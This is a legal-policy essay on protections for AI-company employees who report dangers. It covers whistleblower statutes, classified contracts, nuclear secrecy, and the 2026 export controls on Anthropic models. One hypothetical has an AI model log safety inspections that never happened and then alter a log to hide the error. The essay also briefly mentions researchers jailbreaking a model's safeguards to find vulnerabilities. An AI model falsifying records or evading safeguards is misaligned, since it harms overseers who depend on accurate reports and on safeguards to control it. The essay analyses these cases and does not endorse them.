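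Whether the bill protects an employee who discloses secrets would probably depend on the word "lawful." Giving classified test results to someone without clearance, even someone who works for a senator, can be a crime, so the bill would not protect an employee who did that. If she disclosed a trade secret, the federal immunity would make the disclosure lawful under trade secret law if she suspected a violation of law, but not if she reported only a danger that involved no violation. A company could then argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill therefore did not protect her.

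A court might reject that reading because it would defeat much of the purpose of protecting reports of danger. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that a confidential report to a listed recipient is not misappropriation.

The bill addresses confidentiality agreements more directly by providing that no contract can waive its rights and remedies. The company could not use such an agreement to justify dismissing an employee for making a protected report. The bill does not expressly bar the company from suing the employee for breach of contract, though she could argue that the suit is a form of harassment, which the bill prohibits.

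The bill also has no rules for handling a report after an employee sends it. A detailed report of a security vulnerability could help a thief, yet the bill designates no secure office and creates no FOIA exemption, so federal agencies would have to rely on existing exemptions. Gitau and colleagues also criticise the bill for not covering employees who report violations of state AI law. Those violations would include a breach of SB 53 that broke no federal law and posed no serious danger.

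The bill appears not to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. A single senator could block Grassley's September attempt at unanimous consent. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties used such objections to stop a series of bills in the Senate's last week before the election campaign. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Grassley, a Republican who now chairs the Judiciary Committee, would have less control over the timetable.

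Congress is also considering whether to replace state laws such as SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Representative Jay Obernolte hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. The office of his co-author, Lori Trahan, said the bill would federalise frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If federal agencies took over the reports that California now receives, SB 53's records exemptions would not protect the federal copies, and Congress would have to write new exemptions or leave disclosure to FOIA.

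## Classified work: the Drake case and AI laboratories under government contract

Several AI companies now supply models for the US government's classified networks. An employee who reports a danger there can commit a crime by telling the wrong person, even if her report is accurate and she has already tried official channels. Thomas Drake, a senior executive at the National Security Agency (NSA), faced such a prosecution after years of complaining through those channels.

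### Thomas Drake

Drake joined the NSA in August 2001. He came to believe that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a program that cost more than a billion dollars and was meant to sort intercepted data, when its own staff had already built a cheaper and better system. He also thought the agency was illegally spying on Americans without warrants. By his account, he reported his concerns to his superiors, the agency's lawyers, inspectors general (internal watchdogs) and the intelligence committees in Congress.

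In September 2002, three former NSA officials and a congressional staffer complained about Trailblazer to the Defense Department's inspector general. Drake did not sign the complaint, but he gave investigators evidence from inside the agency. The inspector general's December 2004 report supported much of the criticism. The government kept the report classified, and the public saw only a heavily redacted copy in 2011.

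Drake then began sending information to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, who wrote about mismanagement at the NSA. He says he gave her nothing classified. A grand jury indicted him in April 2010 on ten counts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Leaks and the Law* lists five under the Espionage Act, one of obstruction and four of lying to the FBI. The Espionage Act counts accused him of keeping secret documents. *Settlement Reached in Thomas Drake “Leak” Case* (Aftergood, 2011) explains that officials suspected him of giving classified information to the press but never charged him with it. He faced up to 35 years in prison, according to The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*.

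The case collapsed four days before the trial was due to start in June 2011. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge decides before a criminal trial how each side may use classified evidence. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Senior Executive Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Access of Government Computer* (2011) says the judge's rulings would have put highly classified information into public exhibits without substitutes. The NSA concluded that this would harm national security, so prosecutors dropped all ten counts. Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised access to a computer and received a year's probation and community service. The judge criticised the government for leaving him under investigation for years.

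Drake pleaded guilty and admitted taking official information from the NSA's network and giving it to someone not authorized to receive it, but he did not admit that the information was classified. The head of the Justice Department's criminal division said that people with access to secrets "cannot unilaterally decide to disregard the law". That is a reasonable rule for secrets, but Drake's conviction does not show that he revealed any.

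Drake's case shows the limits of lawful disclosure. The people he was allowed to tell could investigate and criticise Trailblazer, but the inspector general could neither order the NSA to abandon it nor publish classified findings about it. After reporting to them, Drake could not lawfully tell anyone else who could put public pressure on the agency.

### What a cleared employee signs

An employee who receives a security clearance signs the government's Standard Form 312. She promises not to give classified information to anyone without first verifying that the government has authorised that person to receive it. The promise still binds her after she leaves the job, and if she breaks it she may lose her clearance, owe the government any money she earned from the disclosure, and face prosecution. Under the form's terms, she keeps her rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing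 to an inspector general.

Unlike an ordinary confidentiality agreement, this one binds her to the government, so her company cannot release her from it.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. An employee who thinks they have done so can formally challenge the classification, but she must keep the information secret in the meantime. If she gives a document to a reporter because she believes it was improperly classified, a court may not accept that as a defence.

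The ban is also hard to enforce. One of Drake's charges concerned an NSA email congratulating staff on a successful meeting. The agency declassified the email after the indictment. J. William Leonard, who had run the government's classification oversight office, called the decision to classify it the most wilful misuse of the classification system he had seen. He asked for sanctions against the officials responsible, but the government imposed none.

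### The statutes for contractors

Congress has written separate rules for intelligence contractors, defence contractors and other federal contractors. The rules differ in whom a worker can report to and still be protected, and in what she can do if her employer retaliates.

| Statute | Who is covered | Who may be told | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act | Intelligence employees and contractors | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | None in the original Act |
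| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Employees and contractors of the main intelligence agencies | Responsible managers, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence committees and their members | A process that the President must provide |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Defense Department and NASA contractors, except on intelligence work | Responsible managers, contract officials, inspectors general, law enforcement, the Government Accountability Office, any member of Congress, a court or grand jury | A complaint to the inspector general, then a jury trial |
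| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Contractors of other federal agencies, except on intelligence work | Much the same as under section 4701 | Much the same as under section 4701 |

The 1998 Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act gives intelligence workers a way to take classified information to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) explains that Congress meant it for workers whom the 1989 Whistleblower Protection Act excluded. They can report an "urgent concern", which includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the running of an intelligence activity, as well as false statements to Congress and reprisals for earlier reports. A dangerous model could therefore qualify even if nobody had broken a law, but a disagreement about policy would not.

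The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report appears credible, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has a week to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the worker may contact the committees herself, but she must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to contact them securely. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal statutes, notes that courts cannot review the inspector general's decisions.

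The best-known use of the procedure was in 2019, when an intelligence officer reported a phone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress because the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the definition of an "urgent concern." Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what meets that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022).

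Section 3234, as published on govinfo, bars a company that works for one of the main intelligence agencies from retaliating against an employee for a "lawful disclosure" to a listed recipient. The employee must reasonably believe that the disclosure shows a violation of federal law, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But Congress left enforcement to the President, and the section gives the employee no right to sue.

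Employees of defence contractors have stronger rights under section 4701, which also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger. According to the text on govinfo, an employee has three years to complain to the inspector general about a reprisal. If the department denies relief or has issued no order after 210 days, she can sue the company and demand a jury. She can win reinstatement and back pay. No contract can waive these rights. The department also may not hire a company unless the company states that its confidentiality agreements do not stop staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the department's investigators. Section 4712 provides similar protection for employees of other agencies' contractors.

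Neither section creates a right to disclose classified information. Both also exclude a disclosure by a contractor's employee if it relates to an intelligence agency's activities or if the employee discovered the problem while working for one. An engineer on an intelligence agency's project has to rely on section 3234, which protects disclosures to fewer recipients and does not provide for a jury trial.

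Some employees, such as a contractor on an Army intelligence project, may be protected by neither the defence statute (section 4701) nor the intelligence statute (section 3234). Section 4701 does not cover the intelligence community, which is legally defined to include the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Section 3234 covers six named agencies, and those branches are not among them, although the President can add others. Congress could fix this by making the agencies excluded from section 4701 match those covered by section 3234.

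### Losing a clearance and losing a lawsuit

The government can end a contractor's work on a classified project by revoking her clearance, and an employer that hired her for that project may then have little use for her. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job because the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held, 5–3, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for the denial. The Court reasoned that the executive branch was responsible for protecting secrets, and that Congress had not clearly given the board power to review its decisions on clearances.

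*Egan* concerned a government worker, but it also makes retaliation difficult for a contractor's employee to prove. She might persuade a jury that her company wanted to punish her, but the company could reply that she could no longer enter the building without a clearance. Under section 4701, a company is responsible for a reprisal even if an official requested it, unless the request was a binding order within the official's authority. An order to remove someone without a clearance would probably fall within that exception. But the company could still move her to unclassified work, and if it routinely did so for other people, dismissing her would look suspicious.

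Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in 2012, forbids officials to revoke or deny a security clearance in reprisal for a protected report. A worker can appeal within her agency and then request a review by a panel of three inspectors general, which can recommend a remedy. Congress put a similar ban into statute in 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service, it changed the law again in January 2018 to address gaps in the protection of intelligence contractors. The executive branch still conducts these reviews of its own clearance decisions.

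A worker who does reach court may face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had carried secret equipment. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

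The state secrets privilege can end a case. Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, sued the agency for racial discrimination, and in 2005 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his suit because he could not prove his claim without revealing secret assignments. The government can also intervene in a lawsuit between private parties to invoke the privilege. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against a company accused of helping the CIA transport prisoners. An AI company sued by a former employee could therefore benefit from the privilege, although only the government can invoke it.

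Secrecy helped Drake because he was a criminal defendant, and prosecutors who will not show evidence to a jury may have to drop the charges. If he had been suing the NSA for retaliation, the same secrecy could have ended his case.

### Which AI companies do classified work

In spring 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The companies are OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover systems known as Impact Level 6, for information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

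The department says it will put the companies' tools to "lawful operational use" in warfighting, intelligence and its own administration. Its announcement gives no separate terms for Google. An employee cannot tell from the announcement whether a particular project counts as intelligence work, which determines which statute protects her.

OpenAI published more of its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits. The department may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of its safeguards, and provides engineers and safety researchers with clearances. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the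 NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

That last condition affects whistleblowers as well as surveillance. As long as OpenAI's staff work only for other parts of the department, section 4701 should cover many of their reports. If OpenAI signed a contract with the NSA, engineers on that project would lose the right to a jury trial, perhaps without noticing. The published terms contain nothing about how employees may report problems.

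Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, but it refused to allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that on 27 February the President told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic brought two cases because the government relied on two statutes.

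In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the first designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, officials had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason not to trust it. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

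The appeals court's reasons were partly technical. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

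The dispute was over a company's contract terms, not a leak or an employee's report. But it gives other contractors a commercial reason to avoid arguing publicly with the Pentagon about how it uses their models, and perhaps to discourage staff from doing so. Judge Lin's ruling could reassure them, but a company that wins in court may still have lost months of government business.

### An engineer who sees a model fail

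Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a secret clearance and works on a Defense Department network. The company's model helps schedule maintenance on military aircraft. She discovers that the model recorded safety inspections that nobody carried out, then altered a log to hide the error. The record shows where the aircraft are based and which ones can fly, so it is classified.

Her report should qualify under section 4701 as one about a substantial and specific danger, because an aircraft could crash. She does not have to show that the company broke the law, but she does have to report to someone who is both on the statute's list and authorised to receive the classified details.

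A cleared manager responsible for the project meets both conditions, as does the department official who oversees the contract. Either could probably act that day to stop the model from scheduling inspections. The company's safety team at headquarters might understand the failure better, but she may not show the record to anyone there who lacks clearance or a need for the information. She could ask the project's security officer whether she may tell the team in general terms that the model falsified a log. If the officer says no, the company may keep selling the same model to airlines while the people who could fix it don't know about the problem.

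If her managers do nothing, she can take the record to the Defense Department's inspector general through a secure channel. She will have to avoid the ordinary hotline if it runs on an unclassified phone or website. The inspector general can demand the rest of the logs, and section 4701 restricts what the office may reveal about her while it investigates a reprisal.

Section 4701 also lists every member of Congress. Members do not need clearances, but their staff do. The executive branch has long claimed a right to control who sees its secrets. The safest approach is to ask a cleared staffer on the armed services committee for a secure meeting, without giving details in the request. The Government Accountability Office also has cleared staff, but she should check that the particular auditor may receive this record.

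Her own lawyer needs clearance and permission to see the classified record. The federal trade secret immunity does not remove that requirement or let her file the record under seal in an ordinary court. She also cannot give it to California's attorney general. SB 53 protects some reports to that office, but a state cannot authorise her to share federal secrets.

METR could receive the record only if the government cleared its staff and approved their access. A reporter could not lawfully receive it. Robert MacLean's victory would not help the engineer, since what he told a reporter about the air marshals was not classified. She could face prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for people who meant to prevent harm.

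If the same model scheduled flights for the NSA, section 3234 would apply instead. The engineer could still report to a responsible manager, the Defense Department's inspector general or a member of an intelligence committee, but she would lose protection for telling other members of Congress or the Government Accountability Office. An engineer unsure which statute covers her should therefore start with the recipients listed in both. If the failure involved help with a nuclear weapon, the record might also be Restricted Data, which has its own access rules.

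### A secret government AI project

In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what such a project would need if the US government took direct control of AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. One reason to consider government control is security, since a RAND study found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

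Moving AI development under government secrecy would leave an employee far fewer people to warn. The employee with the test report on help with weapons can now go to a state attorney general, to METR with her company's permission, or to the public at the risk of her job. On a classified project, each of those conversations could be a crime. Even a colleague with the same clearance might not be allowed to know about her part of the work, and outside researchers could not repeat her test or point out her mistakes.

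Defenders of secrecy can reply that inspectors general and intelligence committees are better recipients than the press. They can examine the full evidence, question witnesses and compare a whistleblower's account with classified information that no reporter has, all without telling a foreign government how to copy a dangerous capability. The Ukraine complaint shows that the system can work even when the accusation concerns the President, since it reached Congress within weeks and the officer did not have to go to a newspaper.

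This reply is convincing about technical details but less convincing about whether anyone will act in time. The inspector general took more than two years to report on Trailblazer, and a company can train and deploy several models in that time. Inspectors general also depend on the executive branch they oversee. In 2020 President Trump removed the inspector general who had handled the Ukraine complaint, and in January 2025 he dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

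John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, alleged in 2016 that colleagues there had helped reveal the identities of the Trailblazer complainants to the Justice Department and had improperly destroyed documents relevant to Drake's defence. If he is right, using the official channel helped make Drake a suspect.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes remedies for some of these weaknesses. Technical staff could raise concerns through a dissent channel that had to resolve them, not just record them, and a representative could speak for dissenters to keep them anonymous. Congress would give an oversight board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. For emergencies, she suggests a system like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time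 such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

She would also extend whistleblower protection to employees who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard is easier to meet than the current requirement of a "substantial and specific danger", and it suits AI, where testers may see a worrying pattern long before they can say what harm it will cause. If the wider protection covered only disclosures to cleared recipients, it would put few secrets at risk.

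The board would matter most, because it could stop a training run while someone investigated. Its members would need regular access to the models and their own technical staff, or they would depend on the project's managers to explain the evidence. Congress could also require the board to publish an unclassified notice whenever it overruled a safety objection. The notice need not describe the model or name the objector, but legislators without access to the project would know there was an objection to ask about.

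## Nuclear secrecy and export controls: The Progressive case and restrictions on AI models

Documents on classified projects are usually marked secret, but nuclear secrecy law and export controls can also apply to unmarked documents, even ones that a private person compiled from public sources. An employee at an ordinary AI company could therefore hold restricted information without realising it.

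### The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned an article about the hydrogen bomb from Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training. Morland believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and he wanted to show that an outsider could work out the bomb's supposed secret. He read published material, toured weapons plants and interviewed scientists and officials. He had no security clearance and said he had used no classified documents.

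The Department of Energy obtained the draft in early 1979, and the editors also asked the department to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He held that the magazine was not protected by the Supreme Court's 1971 Pentagon Papers decision, which let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the Papers described past events and the government had never shown convincingly how printing them would harm national security. Congress had also passed no law authorising an injunction in that case, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows one.

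Warren accepted that nobody could build a bomb at home from the article, but he worried that it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by steering its scientists away from dead ends. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

That comparison could justify almost any restriction, because it accounts for how bad the disaster would be but not how likely the article was to cause it. A country able to build a hydrogen bomb could also have paid physicists to do Morland's reading. Warren had a stronger argument that a good synthesis can be more useful than its sources, since it shows the reader which of them matter.

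The injunction lasted about six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found similar information in reports on open library shelves at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified the reports by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who was following the case, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator. A small Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, three days after the appeals court had heard arguments. The government dropped the case the next day because the information was no longer secret. The magazine published the article that November, and nobody was prosecuted.

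The appeals court never ruled on Warren's reasoning, so other courts do not have to follow it. But his decision shows that a judge may block publication of a nuclear secret, even though Judge Edmunds refused to block publication of Ford's engine plans. By suing, the government also harmed its interests, because it showed readers that Morland had got something important right.

### Restricted Data and tests of AI models

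The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified. Energy Department regulations provide for classifying even nuclear information that private people generate without a government contract.

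An AI model trained on public documents can do what Morland did, and much faster. If a tester asks it about nuclear weapons and saves the answers, the wording of the Atomic Energy Act could cover the saved file even though no government employee contributed to it. No court appears to have applied the Act to a model's output, and no appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to punish someone for revealing nuclear information that she worked out without access to secrets.

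A person who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or to give an advantage to a foreign nation, can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if they only had reason to believe the data would be used in one of those ways. The Act refers to "any foreign nation", which could include an ally. Current and former government employees and contractors commit a lesser offence, punishable by a fine, if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person.

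OpenAI and Anthropic have handled the problem differently. In the system card for its o1 model (2024), a report on the model's capabilities and risks, OpenAI wrote that it had used only unclassified information in its nuclear tests. It acknowledged that this limited what it could assess and that a full assessment would need the Energy Department's help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes leaving the nuclear tests to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic does not publish.

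The NNSA has good reason to say so little, because marking each answer right or wrong would reveal secrets, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did. Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology, without exchanging secrets. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to write artificial conversations for testing. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful requests in those tests and flagged none of the harmless ones.

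Because of this division of work, an employee who thinks her managers have ignored a bad result from the NNSA may know only a score and a sentence of advice. She can describe these to an official with little risk of revealing how to build a weapon. The risk is greater if her own test report contains the model's detailed answers about nuclear weapons. She cannot tell whether an answer is Restricted Data without knowing the secret, and emailing it to an expert to find out could be an unlawful disclosure. It would be safer to tell the Energy Department in general terms that the model answered a weapons question, and ask how to deliver the file.

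### How export controls apply to information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses its Export Administration Regulations to control exports of civilian goods and information that could also have military uses. Whether an employee needs a licence to share a document depends on what information it contains, whether that information is already public, and who will receive it.

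The statute gives "technology" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary speech. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the term covers information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, software or other technology. Instructions for making a controlled chemical would qualify, but a statement that a model gives people such instructions probably would not, because nobody could make the chemical from the statement.

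Sending technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", according to the rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. If an American engineer explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats that as an export to China. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are American citizens or lawful permanent residents. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to technology, is not necessarily a release, because the person may have learned nothing from it.

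The regulations exclude published information, meaning unclassified information that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, which scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. An AI company's internal test report will rarely qualify as fundamental research, because the staff who wrote it have normally agreed to keep it confidential. Parts of the report that only repeat public sources can still be excluded as published information. Restricted Data law is stricter about such material, because publishing a nuclear secret does not by itself declassify it.

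The State Department regulates weapons and other military items separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These regulations control "technical data" needed to design, make or use the items on a government list, but not information in the public domain. A model's answer that would help someone design a missile might fall under these regulations instead of the Commerce Department's.

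A wilful violation of either set of regulations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Commerce can also impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter meant to break the rules. The statutory maximum is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Courts have often avoided deciding whether the First Amendment lets the government require a licence to share information. In *Stagg*, a constitutional challenge to the arms regulations, the Second Circuit (2020) found that the plaintiff's plans needed no licence, so it did not decide the constitutional claims. The government similarly tried to end another challenge, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). After moving computer files for 3-D printed guns out of the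 arms regulations, it argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned advanced chips but also controlled unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while still letting buyers who accepted security conditions obtain it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

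Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule remained on the books, unenforced, for another 18 months, although Harvard Law Review treats the announcement as the end of it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS formally rescinded the rule with effect from 19 November 2026 and deleted the control on weights.

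An employee still cannot assume that she may send weights abroad. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, because weights and a model's architecture together make up the whole working model. Even without their own entry on the control list, weights could need a licence if they are going to an embargoed country or a military user.

The November rule added a control on remote access to advanced chips, aimed at companies that are headquartered in China or certain other countries and rent computing power in data centres elsewhere. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant change, since BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. Although the rule does not restrict safety reports, it shows BIS extending its controls from handing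 something over to letting someone use it, as it had already done that summer with two AI models.

### The 2026 controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was intended for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

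The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. American users could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models were unaffected.

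According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no details about this risk. The company later learned that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

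Commerce withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June it issued a letter exempting some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, that letter did not address Fable 5. As worded, it let a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

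The controls therefore lasted 18 days. S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as partial, but the letter of 30 June contains no such limit. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed.

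The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation that lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence. BIS had often used these "is informed" letters for sales of chip equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The regulation concerns military intelligence users in listed countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown adds that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

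Commerce could reply that someone can obtain a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means asking the model enough questions to train a copy on its answers. The Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. That seems right about the present rules, but it is also a reason for Congress to write better ones. Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access.

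No court settled the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As with *The Progressive*, the restriction ended before an appeals court could rule on whether it was lawful.

The factual basis is also disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran that test itself and had billions of dollars at stake. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its evidence. They asked whether other public models had the same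 capability and whether the department had followed the interagency process that one of the statutes it cited requires.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, S&P Global reports. He said that "is informed" letters do not need the interagency review that licences do. This answers only part of the legislators' question, because Lutnick also relied in his letter on a separate power to control emerging technologies. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not voluntarily share new models with the government before release.

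The government may need to act quickly when it learns that a hostile intelligence service could exploit a model, and publishing its reasons might tell that service where to look. But private letters leave both companies and employees uninformed. A tester cannot look up a letter that BIS sent only to her chief executive, so she may not know that her company needs a licence to let a foreign colleague use the model she is testing.

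Amazon's safety report contributed to a worldwide shutdown, although the model's developer considered the findings minor. Anthropic has since proposed four measures for judging a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards: how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. An employee could explain all four to an official without disclosing the prompt.

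### Sending the safety report to a foreign recipient

Most of the employee's report on a model's help with weapons is probably not controlled technology. No court has ruled on such a report, so the middle column below is based on the wording of the rules.

| Part of the report | Is it probably controlled? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that the model helps people build weapons | No, because it does not explain how to make anything | Very little, if the finding is stated generally |
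| Test scores and a general description of the method | Probably not | A detailed method could reveal how to develop a controlled item |
| Prompts that get past the safeguards | Usually not, unless they contain controlled information themselves | Commerce has not explained how it classifies jailbreaks |
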